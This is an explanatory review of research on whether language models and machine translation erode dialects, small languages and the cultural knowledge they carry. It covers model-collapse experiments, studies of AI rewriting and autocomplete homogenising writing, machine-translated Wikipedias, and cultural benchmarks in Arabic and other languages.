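In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested two models over ten generations of training on model-written text. Each had seven billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the model in the 2024 story experiment. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. Rarer constructions disappeared before common ones, as the researchers had predicted.

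They also tested word forms in English, German and Turkish, and regular forms gained ground on irregular ones in all three. German, for example, has both *buk* and the more regular *backte* for "baked", and a loop of this kind would favour *backte*. People also regularise language when they pass it on, and the models' preference for regular forms closely followed a curve from research on human speakers. Some of the changes in these loops therefore also happen when people pass on language.

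Filtering helped in this experiment. Guo, Wu and Yiu measured how consistently the models used similar sentence structures for similar meanings. Without a filter, consistency rose for three generations, to 0.47, and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Using a larger model to select the 70 per cent of passages that best conveyed their content, based on tasks such as answering questions about them, prevented this decline. Keeping a random 70 per cent did not prevent it. A developer could try the same filter on dialect text, but the larger model would have to process the dialect well, or it would discard good passages.

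Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 measure what happens to a dialect or a small language. German and Turkish have plenty of text, and other recent work measures different outcomes. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) uses realistic mixtures, in which up to half the text is model-written, but focuses on abilities such as reasoning. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tracks social bias in model-written biographies.

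In the biography experiment's control, a model trains repeatedly on the human text alone. A study of Bavarian could use the same control and count forms such as *wennsd* and *mia* after each round, with and without model-written text, to see whether these forms disappear faster than their Standard German equivalents.

Without such studies, the case that small varieties will suffer most rests on theory. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that a small body of human text is easier to swamp with synthetic text and that its features are already rare in the corpus as a whole. In one mathematical model they use, reducing a system's error tenfold takes ten times as much text if people wrote all of it, but 100 times as much if a tenth is synthetic. They accept that this model may be too pessimistic. Even a tenfold increase would be out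 of reach for most dialects.

### Synthetic text for scarce varieties

Developers who want a model to write in a language variety with little existing text may have to use synthetic text. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people for a model's training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. A chatbot can produce thousands of dialect sentences in an afternoon.

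Synthetic text can be useful for training. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, training on software-generated conversations made a model considerably better at recognising which variety real people had used. But synthetic text can also displace the usage it imitates. For example, a model trained on GPT-4o's attempts at Naija would learn some of the BBC's spellings.

The danger is greatest when models are trained repeatedly on model output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other. In its theory, a model can train entirely on another model's text without collapsing, provided that the other model learns only from stable sources. Training on one batch of synthetic Bavarian from a model trained on human Bavarian should therefore be much safer than a chain in which each model trains on the previous one's output.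 But even a single batch can contain the first model's mistakes, because a stable source can still be inaccurate.

Zaghouani's *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (June 2026) offers 12 guidelines for projects that use language models to build dialect collections. The main one is that synthetic text may supplement human text but never replace it. Projects should store the two separately and record which model and prompt produced each synthetic item. Before a model drafts a dictionary entry or an example sentence, a search program should find real examples for it to work from.

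Much of the advice aims to stop a model from drifting into the standard language. A prompt for Tunisian Arabic, for instance, should tell the model to mark the future with *besh* instead of the standard *sawfa*. Native speakers should review everything before release. Regular audits should then count typical dialect features, such as *barsha*, a North African word for "a lot", and any decline from one version to the next should be investigated. The audits should also check for drift towards better-known dialects, which could displace a small one just as the standard can.

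For large projects, Zaghouani suggests limiting synthetic text to perhaps 20 per cent of a dataset. This limit would allow little growth in the datasets that most need more text. A developer starting with the roughly 25,000 Naija sentences that Adelani and colleagues estimate are online could add only 6,250 synthetic ones. Zaghouani gives 20 per cent as an example, and no experiment shows that it is safe or that 40 per cent is harmful. He proposes trials of the guidelines, including a comparison of how fast dialect drifts with and without prompts that name it, but has not carried them out.

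Audits are limited too, because they find only the losses that someone thought to count. Painter and colleagues rewarded models for using dialect features and found that a text can contain all the right features and still sound wrong. Speakers would notice the problem, but their time is expensive. If they have to correct most of what a model writes, a project might do better to pay them to write or record something new.

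## Studies of people's writing and of the web since chatbots

Corpus counts can't show whether chatbots cause loss, because they reflect changes in crawling and filtering as well as in people's writing. Some researchers have instead compared writing from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Others have tested how models change people's drafts, or examined partly machine-written websites. Most of the writing studies use English texts and measure style, which is only loosely related to dialect.

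### Whether writing has become more uniform

The largest of these studies, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), covers more than 880,000 texts and was published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. The researchers began with texts posted online: 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from the American local news network Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text for complexity, based partly on its vocabulary, and calculated how much the scores varied in each month from January 2018. The variance is high when some people write simply and others elaborately.

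The variance trended downwards in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts, it had already been falling for years, and after the release it fell nearly three times as fast. On Reddit, a slight downward trend also steepened. Only the news articles showed a sudden drop at the release. A sudden drop is odd if reporters took up chatbots gradually, and a change in how Patch ran its sites could also have caused it.

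To connect the declines to chatbots, the researchers used a detector to estimate how much of each month's text a model had written. They then tested whether this share helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and for Reddit, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because it uses the previous 20 months of data to predict each month, and the collection has only 24 months after ChatGPT's release. Prediction also doesn't establish cause. For example, an influx of new members could have both brought more machine-written stories to the forum and changed how people there wrote.

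### What models do to a draft

The second part of the study is an experiment, so it gives better evidence about causes. Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The table shows how the variance in complexity changed under two of the rewriting instructions.

| Model and instruction | Abstracts (%) | Reddit stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
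| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21 | −16 |
| Gemini Pro, correct the grammar | −18 | −24 |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22 | −31 |
| GPT-3.5, correct the grammar | −21 | −25 |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29 | −50 |
| Llama 3 70B, correct the grammar | +23 | −24 |

The paper reports that variance fell by 21 to 50 per cent, a range that leaves out the two smallest falls and the one increase. Variance is measured in squared units, so these percentages overstate the change in how far a text typically lies from the average. A 25 per cent fall in variance shrinks that distance by about 13 per cent. The meaning of the texts barely changed. 87 per cent of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical.

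The experiment shows that these models make texts more uniform when people accept every suggested change, but many people would keep some changes and undo others. All three models are also old now, and newer ones might edit more lightly or more heavily.

The researchers also tested whether rewriting hides who wrote a text. They trained classifiers to predict writers' age group, gender, politics and personality, then tested them on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six points on average. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from random guessing. The classifiers attributed the rewritten texts to older, male and politically liberal people more often than they did the originals. However, they were trained only on original texts, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar style, and training on rewritten texts might recover some of the lost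 accuracy.

A third set of tests measured links between particular words and personal traits. Some of the links that the paper describes as erased hardly changed. For instance, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

None of these measurements would detect the loss of a dialect. If every member of a forum replaced "y'all" with "you", the variance in complexity might not change.

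### Phrases from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

An Indian office worker might write "Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest". Asked to polish this, a model may return "Please complete the task and respond promptly". Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, call this "cultural ghosting": the meaning survives, but the phrases that mark the writer's variety of English do not. They measured it with an erasure rate:

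erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) ÷ markers in the original

The example contains three markers: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back". If the output keeps only "revert back", the rate is (3 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67.

The researchers compiled a list of 108 markers and searched for them in 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles. The texts came from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, with American English for comparison. Five open models with seven or eight billion parameters rewrote each text under three instructions, which produced 22,350 outputs. When the instruction was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed:

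- 71.5 per cent of markers of politeness or social position, such as "kindly" or the Singaporean particle "lah"
- 56.3 per cent of grammatical markers, such as "discuss about"
- 37.1 per cent of vocabulary markers, such as "prepone" (to move something to an earlier time)

Altogether, the models removed 53 per cent of the markers under this instruction. The paper also reports an average erasure rate of 11.6 per cent for the same outputs, and 10.3 per cent across all three instructions, but doesn't explain the difference. The collection had 624 markers in 1,490 texts, so at least 866 texts had none. Counting those texts as losing nothing would explain the low average, and the researchers' statistical tests do seem to include every text. So the 53 per cent figure is probably a better guide to what happens to a phrase like "do the needful".

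Telling the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average erasure rate by 29 per cent compared with the instruction about professional writing. But a neutral request to improve clarity and grammar, with no mention of culture, reduced it by 19 per cent. Much of the erasure therefore depended on the word "professional", which a company that builds a writing tool can change without retraining the model. In a smaller trial of 200 texts, forcing the models to copy the marked phrases reduced erasure by 47 per cent.

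Navneet and colleagues argue that models can keep these markers without losing any meaning. Their comparison of the five models gives some reason to doubt this, because the models that removed more markers stayed closer to the original meaning. Mistral-7B removed the most and Qwen3-8B the fewest. The researchers attribute Qwen3's result to its more varied training, but they did not test this. Qwen3 may instead have sometimes repeated the user's text inside a longer reply, which would keep the markers but lower the similarity score.

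The researchers also checked their results with software and another language model instead of asking speakers. Some Indian professionals would be annoyed to lose "kindly", which can express respect for a superior. Others may ask for more professional English because they want to sound less Indian to a foreign client.

### Suggestions that appear while people type

Autocomplete offers words before the writer has chosen any, unlike a chatbot asked to revise a draft. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested the effect of autocomplete on 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in only one country. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About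 half the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

The researchers used software to rate how similar the Indian and American texts were. The average similarity was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everyone did. The difference was a little under half the typical spread of the scores (an effect size of 0.44), which researchers usually consider small to medium.

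Two groups who receive suggestions from the same model will tend to write more alike, whichever culture the model favours. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who received suggestions with people from the other country who did not. Suggestions moved Indian texts towards unassisted American writing (effect size 0.22) and American texts towards unassisted Indian writing (0.12). Both effects are small, and they are less certain than they look because the statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of essays from only 118 people as separate observations.

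A second test gave clearer results. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 83 per cent without suggestions to 60 per cent with them, only slightly better than the roughly 55 per cent it would have scored in that group by always guessing "Indian". Corrected grammar is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

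The suggestions also affected what people wrote about. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Three Indian participants who had suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of those who didn't. The share of essays about Christmas barely rose, from three out of 24 without suggestions to five out of 36 with them. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. Another, who had suggestions, called Diwali "a time filled with happiness and warmth", though the essay also mentioned lamps and fireworks.

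People still have good reason to use such tools, because they save time. Indian participants finished a task in about three minutes with suggestions, compared with more than four and a half without. On average, about half of their final text came from GPT-4o, compared with 42 per cent for the Americans. The Indian participants also had to modify suggestions in slightly more of their tasks than the Americans did.

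This is some of the most direct evidence that writing tools can replace regional ways of writing, because real people produced the texts and decided what to keep. But Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether participants went on writing this way afterwards. They also compared GPT-4o's suggestions only with no suggestions, and any tool that offers everyone the same phrases might have made the participants' emails more alike. A third group, with suggestions from a model trained mainly on Indian English, would have helped to separate the effect of GPT-4o's training from that of autocomplete in general.

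### Machine-translated pages

The web had filled with machine-written text in small languages before chatbots became common. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (January 2024) examined 6.38 billion sentences that appear online in more than one language. It grouped them into sets of translations of each other, and 57.1 per cent of the sentences belonged to sets that span three or more languages. A sentence that exists in eight or more languages has often been translated by machine, since few site owners would pay that many translators.

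Small languages were more affected. A sentence in the ten languages with the least text belonged to a set of matching sentences in 8.6 languages on average, compared with four for the ten languages with the most text. The most widely translated sentences were also shorter and easier to predict. English sentences averaged 104 characters when they had a match in only one other language and 60 when they belonged to sets of eight or more languages.

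The 57 per cent covers only sentences for which the researchers had found a translation, though people often quote it as a share of the whole web. A village club's page that exists only in Bavarian would not be counted. Also, not all widely translated sentences are machine translations. People have translated the Bible into hundreds of languages, so scripture may account for some of the difference between large and small languages.

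Machine translation adds pages to the web without reducing the amount that speakers write, but it can make their writing harder to find. If someone searches in a small language for how to treat a fever, ten translated pages from an advertising site may appear above the one a local nurse wrote.

### Small Wikipedias

Many small languages depend on Wikipedia for much of their online text, and outsiders can easily fill a small edition. Quartz's *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI’s data problem* (2020) reported that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written most of the Scots edition, without a chatbot. Too few Scots speakers were checking the edition, and for years a developer looking for Scots text would have found a lot of invented Scots.

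Software makes this faster. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 Wikipedia articles in several languages for signs of automation. An article counted if it was created with Wikipedia's translation tool or by an account whose name ended in "bot", or if such accounts made up most of its recent editors. Overall, 13.3 per cent of the articles counted. The share was 41.5 per cent in Swahili (44 of 106 articles), 15 per cent in Hindi and at most 7 per cent in most European editions.

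These figures don't measure the articles' quality. A fluent speaker can start with the translation tool and correct every sentence, and a bot may have changed only the formatting. The articles covered concepts the researchers chose, so the share across all of Swahili Wikipedia may differ. When the researchers left out the flagged articles, their measure of how differently the editions describe religion hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring for Swahili, because it suggests that translated articles had not made the editions' accounts much more alike.

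Some editors would like more automation. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on writing Wikipedia articles automatically, points out that editors in African and other low-resource languages struggle to find sources in those languages. It concludes that tools for creating articles would clearly benefit them. But most of the studies it covers used only English, and it warns that the methods may not work in other languages without significant changes.

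#### The closure of the Greenlandic edition

Greenlandic Wikipedia shows what can happen when almost nobody corrects machine translations. On 12 September 2025, the Wikimedia committee that oversees language editions accepted a proposal to close it. According to the committee's statement, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some text came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, later, from tools such as Google Translate, which had often produced "nonsense that could misrepresent the language". The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, spent time finding and deleting such text.

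The committee moved any remaining content to the Incubator, a site where Wikipedia editions can start or restart. The closure destroyed little writing by Greenlandic speakers, because the edition had never contained much. It may help future models by removing a source of bad training text, though copies of the old pages probably survive in web archives.

Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes the danger as a "doom loop", in which poor translations become training text for the next translation program. It resembles the loops in the experiments on model-written text, except that it starts with text that is already wrong. According to the article, many pages looked like Greenlandic to outsiders, but people who knew the language found them incorrect or unreadable. A quality filter that counts full stops and paragraph lengths would also have trouble detecting these errors.

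The case is weak evidence for the argument about standard language, though. The translation programs wrote bad Greenlandic because they had too little good text to learn from; they did not replace a dialect with a standard. The shortage of volunteers has older causes. According to Eurac Research, Danish is still the main language of Greenland's administration, partly because Danes fill many of the posts that require higher education. It is also the main teaching language from upper secondary school onwards. Greenlanders who learned to write essays in Danish may never have written, or wanted to write, an encyclopedia article in Greenlandic.

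Greenlandic also has its own standard, based on the west coast dialect. People in the east speak Tunumiisut and those in the far north speak Inuktun, but both groups must use the western standard at school and in official dealings. A thriving Greenlandic Wikipedia would probably have used that standard and done little for the other two varieties.

### Whether people write less dialect than before

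None of these studies of writing tracks how much dialect people write over time. Sourati and colleagues followed English texts for several years but did not count dialect features. Navneet and colleagues counted regional features but had models rewrite old texts. Agarwal and colleagues observed people writing, but only once. The studies therefore don't show whether Bavarians, for example, write more or less dialect than they did in 2022.

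Phones and social media seem to have given people new places to write in dialect before chatbots arrived. South Tyroleans text each other in dialect, and some Basque speakers post in non-standard forms on social media. A generation ago, much of this would have been spoken and left no text. Naija has also moved into more public writing, including Wikipedia. These examples suggest that written dialect grew with messaging, but they don't show how fast, and most don't cover the years since ChatGPT.

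Others think communication technology mainly makes language more uniform. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, describes a gradual narrowing of linguistic variation that began before language models. Both accounts can be true, because a young Bavarian may text in dialect every day and still use fewer of the village's own words than a grandparent who never wrote them down.

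Changes in typing tools would complicate any before-and-after comparison. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* reports that mainstream devices, browsers and applications do not support more than 6,000 of the world's 7,000 or so living languages. If a phone maker added a keyboard for one of them, it might increase writing in that language by more than chatbots reduced it, and a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that chatbots had done no harm.

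Private messages are the most important place to look and the hardest to study. Public posts are easier to collect, but people may avoid dialect in public for reasons unrelated to AI. Writing tools have also moved closer to informal writing. Agarwal and colleagues note that Chrome and Edge now turn on autocomplete by default, so suggestions can reach people who never open a chatbot. Their participants accepted only 12 per cent of the suggestions they saw and typed past most of the others within half a second. Someone writing to a sister in dialect could ignore standard-language suggestions just as easily, unless accepting them was quicker.

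## Research on the cultural knowledge carried by a language variety

If people wrote less in dialect, cultural knowledge would be lost along with words only if it was recorded nowhere else. Computer scientists have rarely looked for such knowledge. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) surveyed 127 papers on culture in language technology and found that most relied on standard languages or national borders. Botanists and linguists have done more of the relevant fieldwork, mainly in communities that write very little.

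### What translation can and cannot save

Some knowledge expressed in a language variety can be translated without loss. For example, the 1966 dictionary that Bui and colleagues used to test models on the Mainz dialect defines *Schlobb* as a bow or a knot. A child in Mainz who learns only the Standard German word *Schleife* can still learn how to tie a bow.

Other knowledge exists only in the speech or texts of one variety. Pesquisa FAPESP's *A neglected threat to ethnobotany* reports that about 50,000 people in the Brazilian Amazon speak Ticuna, and that researchers have found more than 150 medicinal uses of plants only among them. A sentence of Portuguese could explain each use, but a Ticuna speaker first has to describe it to someone who writes it down.

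In a third kind, the meaning lies partly in the form itself. A Saudi who agrees to do a favour may say *abshir*, which literally means "rejoice" but here means "consider it done" (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Fluency*). In Yoruba, the pronoun for "they" can also refer respectfully to one person (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024, *Aya Dataset*). A translator into English has to choose between "they", which sounds like several people, and "she", which drops the respect. The "kindly" that models often deleted from Indian emails is a similar case.

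Kinship terms and jokes also depend on their wording. Arabic has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, where English has only "uncle". A translator can write "mother's brother", but English speakers don't address an uncle that way. People in Mainz may call a good wine a *Mauldabbezierer*, roughly "mouth paperhanger". The dictionary's explanation that this is playful praise preserves the information but little of the humor.

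A name can also describe the thing it names. The linguist Wilmar D'Angelis told Pesquisa FAPESP that in Tupi, a Brazilian language, *mangará* refers to a group of plants with edible tubers and ginger is *mangarataia*, "mangará that burns". Someone who switches to the Portuguese name can still cook with ginger but loses the description contained in the Tupi word.

### A count of medicinal plant uses

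The best-known attempt to measure knowledge of the second kind is a 2021 study by Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte. They matched 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species with 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*. More than 75 per cent of the uses appeared in only one language. Mongabay's *extinction of indigenous languages leads to loss of exclusive knowledge* reports that the figure was 91 per cent in northwest Amazonia, where the study covered 645 species and 37 languages.

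Many of these languages may not survive the century. Threatened languages accounted for over 86 per cent of the unique plant uses in North America and Amazonia, and 31 per cent in New Guinea. Less than 5 per cent of the plant species were threatened, so the knowledge seems likely to disappear before the plants. But conservationists had not assessed about two-thirds of the plants associated with threatened languages in the two American regions.

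The researchers sorted the uses into 20 broad categories, such as digestion or dental health. According to Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries*, they called a use unique if their sources cited it for only one language. If speakers of one language took a plant for stomach ache and speakers of another took it for constipation, both uses would fall under digestion and count as shared. The researchers therefore consider their estimate conservative.

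Gaps in the records, by contrast, inflate the estimate of how much knowledge is unique to one language. Suppose the speakers of two languages know the same 100 remedies, and a botanist records a random half of them in each language. On average, 25 remedies will appear in both records, 50 in only one and 25 in neither. Two-thirds of the 75 recorded remedies would then look unique to one language, even though speakers of both languages know all of them.

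The existing records have large gaps. The 2021 study took its data on northwest Amazonian plants from a single book, published in 1990. *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026) covered the whole Amazon basin and collected 90,536 reports of plant uses of all kinds from 700 publications. Five Indigenous cultures supplied 47 per cent of the reports, and half of the region's Indigenous groups did not appear. The study found that 74 per cent of the uses were each recorded in only one culture, but this figure must partly reflect where botanists chose to work.

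Cámara-Leret and colleagues estimate that the recorded knowledge would shrink by 26 per cent if the threatened languages disappeared. This is a worst case, which assumes that every use disappears along with its language. They still think the figure may be too low, because most of the missing groups also speak threatened languages. If all the reports with no named language came from threatened languages, the loss would be 61 per cent.

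These counts are good evidence that much of what botanists have recorded comes from speakers of threatened languages, and that the records of different groups overlap little. They cannot prove that no other group knows a remedy, or that the remedy works. The Amazon reports date from 1504 to 2023, and the researchers did not separate remedies still in use from abandoned ones.

Every use counted is already in print. If the last Ticuna speaker died, the 150 uses would still be in the scientific literature, where a model could learn them. The greater loss would be knowledge that no botanist had asked about, including details of preparation and dosage.

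### Whether knowledge disappears with its language

Researchers have to test people to find out whether those who lose a language also lose what its speakers know. Kik, Adamec and colleagues (2021), in *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*, surveyed 6,190 secondary-school students with 392 Indigenous languages between them. The students reported that 91 per cent of their parents spoke an Indigenous language fluently, but only 58 per cent of the students considered themselves fluent.

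Students with weaker language skills also knew fewer birds and fewer traditional uses of plants, even after the researchers allowed for family background and growing up in a town. When students could not name a plant in an Indigenous language, they could answer in English or Tok Pisin, the English-based creole that most of their families speak at home. Ten species dominated the medicinal uses they gave in those two languages. Only two of the ten are native to the country, and the others include papaya, citrus and aloe vera.

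The test may exaggerate the link, because it relied heavily on naming species. A student who had forgotten a bird's name but knew where it nested would have scored nothing. Kik and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that people need to recognise and name a species before they can learn much else about it.

Cultural knowledge can also decline while children still learn the language. About 180 people in northern Australia speak Kune, and their small children speak it fluently. For *Patterns in the transmission of traditional ecological knowledge*, Si (2020) showed 13 Kune speakers pictures of about 80 plants. The oldest speaker, aged 80, gave names for close to 80 per cent of them, while those aged 19 to 25 gave names for 20 to 30 per cent. Younger speakers tended to use one word for several similar acacias that an older person would distinguish. Nearly everyone could name the common food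 plants, and Si suggests that changes in diet may explain much of the age difference in naming the others.

Other cases that Si reviews show mixed results. In Mexico, the Ixcatec have kept a strong knowledge of plants and animals despite severe language loss. Young Australians whose community switched from Marra to Kriol, a creole, know less about nature than their elders but have kept much of their knowledge of kinship. So even knowledge that seems tied to particular words can sometimes carry over into a new language.

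Neighbours who speak differently may also know much the same things. For *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* (2026), De Canio, Nepote and colleagues interviewed 90 people in southern Italy about wild plants. Half lived in villages that northern Italians settled in the Middle Ages, and half in the surrounding villages. The interviewees mentioned 127 plants, and both groups mentioned 74 of them. Seven plant names in the settlers' villages had no counterpart in the surrounding dialects, and several of these names survive for plants that people no longer gather. The study compares villages rather than language varieties, because the settlers' speech has largely merged with that of their neighbours.

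This fieldwork supports a loose link between language and knowledge, and none of it concerns AI. Many of the languages have hardly any written text for a filter to exclude, so a developer who kept every web page written in dialect would still preserve very little of what a Kune elder knows about acacias. In Papua New Guinea, the language that most often replaces local languages is itself a creole.

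### What models know about local customs

Researchers can test models directly on customs that people do write about. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, on subjects such as weddings. Each conversation appears in both Modern Standard Arabic and the country's dialect, and the model has to choose the culturally appropriate reply from three.

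| Model | Correct in Standard Arabic (%) | Correct in dialect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| SILMA-9B | 78.3 | 71.6 |
| Hala-9B | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 41.2 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The two large models, which newer ones have since replaced, did equally well in Standard Arabic and in dialect. Most of the small models scored several points lower in dialect. On questions about customs specific to one country, GPT-5 still scored 91 per cent in Standard Arabic and 92 per cent in dialect.

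The large models were less reliable at writing the dialects. When the researchers asked for a reply in a particular country's dialect, the classifier GlotLID recognised that dialect in 45 per cent of GPT-5's replies and 51 per cent of Gemini's. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the classifier, which recognised Standard Arabic in only about three-quarters of the replies meant to be in it.

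A test of Saudi dialect produced much lower scores. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, who work at the AI company Perle, had native speakers write 31 questions about idioms, indirect speech and customs. In one, a speaker tells someone to "blue the grocery", which means to dash to the shop. The graders gave points for each element of a correct answer and subtracted points for errors:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ maximum points

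An answer that earned six of ten points but contained an error worth three would score 30 per cent. In August 2026, Kimi K3 averaged 53.1 per cent, GPT-5.6 52.6, Gemini 3.7 50.7 and Claude Opus 5 42.7. Only 11 per cent of the errors were inventions. The largest group, 37 per cent, was misleading or unclear explanations, including ones that got the level of formality wrong.

The question writers revised or discarded any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial. The test therefore contains only hard questions, and its scores don't mean that the models understand only half of what Saudis say. The test also has no Standard Arabic version, so nobody can tell how much of the difficulty comes from the dialect.

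#### What a high score in the standard language shows

GPT-5's score of 94 per cent in Standard Arabic is strong evidence, at least for everyday customs, against the version of the erasure argument which holds that a model trained mostly on standard text will not learn how people live in places where they speak another variety. Arabs write a great deal about food and weddings in the standard language, and a model can learn from that. GPT-5 probably also saw plenty of dialect in training, so the score doesn't prove that the standard text would have been enough.

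Another version of the claim is that some meaning is lost because the standard language cannot express it. The Arabic conversations cannot test this, because their writers composed each one in Standard Arabic and then translated it into dialect. Meaning that exists only in the dialect's forms was therefore unlikely to appear in them. The Saudi questions specifically target that kind of meaning, and the models did poorly on them.

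Multiple-choice questions may also overstate what models know. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) warn that a model can pick the right option by matching patterns. They tested several models on the culture of the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest peoples. Most models lacked the cultural knowledge even when asked in English. Switching to Igbo did not make this significantly worse, but mainly made their language clumsier. Improving the models' Igbo grammar alone would therefore not give them the missing knowledge.

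### Where language and culture diverge

If culture does not follow language, adding text in a variety may not add knowledge of the people who speak it. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility about their own collection of example requests and answers, but they do not measure it. They note that the French examples might contain a lot about the history, food and songs of France and little about French speakers in Québec, Togo or Senegal. This imbalance is plausible because a few volunteers wrote most of the examples in some languages.

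Culture also varies among speakers of a single language. Liu and colleagues mention that people in southern China usually eat tofu pudding sweet, while people in the north eat it salty. Text in a small language may also have no local content, as with the Bible translations that make up a large part of many corpora.

The Arabic test offers some support for this objection. Fanar-1-9B, a small model built for Arabic, answered 39 per cent of the Standard Arabic questions correctly. When the researchers told it which region and country each conversation came from, it answered 62 per cent correctly. The model evidently contained information about many of the customs but failed to identify which country's to apply. A dialect should indicate the country, yet without the hint Fanar scored only 35 per cent on the dialect questions.

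#### Evidence that the local language helps

The largest study of the question favours the local language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages, including Chinese, Greek, Nepali and Telugu. They asked questions about local culture and questions with no cultural content, each in English and in the local language. Models usually understand English better, which can hide any advantage of the local language, so the researchers subtracted one gap from the other:

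knowledge gap = (local score − English score, on cultural questions) − (local score − English score, on general questions)

The scores account for the difficulty of each question. In Telugu and Nepali, models scored 0.27 lower than in English on cultural questions and 1.22 lower on general ones. The knowledge gap is the difference between these figures, 0.95 in favour of the local languages. It was positive in 98 per cent of model and language combinations. Most of the company models did well enough in the local languages to show an advantage on cultural questions even without correction.

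Translation could account for part of this result. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, while a model translated the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it would lower the local scores on the general questions and the English scores on the cultural ones, and both effects would widen the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English translations, which should limit the problem. The study also covers national languages with exams and textbooks, so its results may not apply to Bavarian or Naija.

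Zhang and colleagues also examined five models that developers had trained further on Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered cultural questions better in the language of their extra training than in English. But the knowledge gap was larger than in general-purpose models only for the Greek and Polish models, and it was slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Extra text in a language seems to improve a model's command of it quite reliably, but adds local knowledge only sometimes.

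A developer who wants a model to know about Senegal should therefore choose text by place as well as by language. French newspapers from Dakar might help more than another million pages from Paris. Text in Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal, might also help. The Aya project did not originally list Wolof, but added it after volunteers contributed enough text.

### Knowledge that people do not want collected

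Some communities do not want outsiders to collect their knowledge. Singh and colleagues list cultural beliefs about sharing data among the possible reasons why some regions contributed much less than others, though they did not investigate this. Cámara-Leret told Pesquisa FAPESP that people in northwest Amazonia who want to become traditional healers spend years isolated in the forest by day and learning from their elders by night. A community that teaches its remedies this way might reasonably object to a chatbot that gives them to anyone who asks, and exclusion from training corpora protects it from that.

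Communities can no longer choose whether to share much of this knowledge. Cámara-Leret and colleagues have put more than 76,000 reports of Amazonian plant uses online, partly so that Indigenous communities can recover knowledge they have lost. The people who described their remedies to botanists in earlier centuries could not have foreseen a public database or a language model trained on it.

Communities can also make records mainly for themselves. On the Karitiana reserve in Brazil, elders, leaders, gatherers and teachers helped compile a lexicon of local plants and animals in their own language. Mongabay reports that the lexicon was designed for lessons at the reserve's bilingual school.
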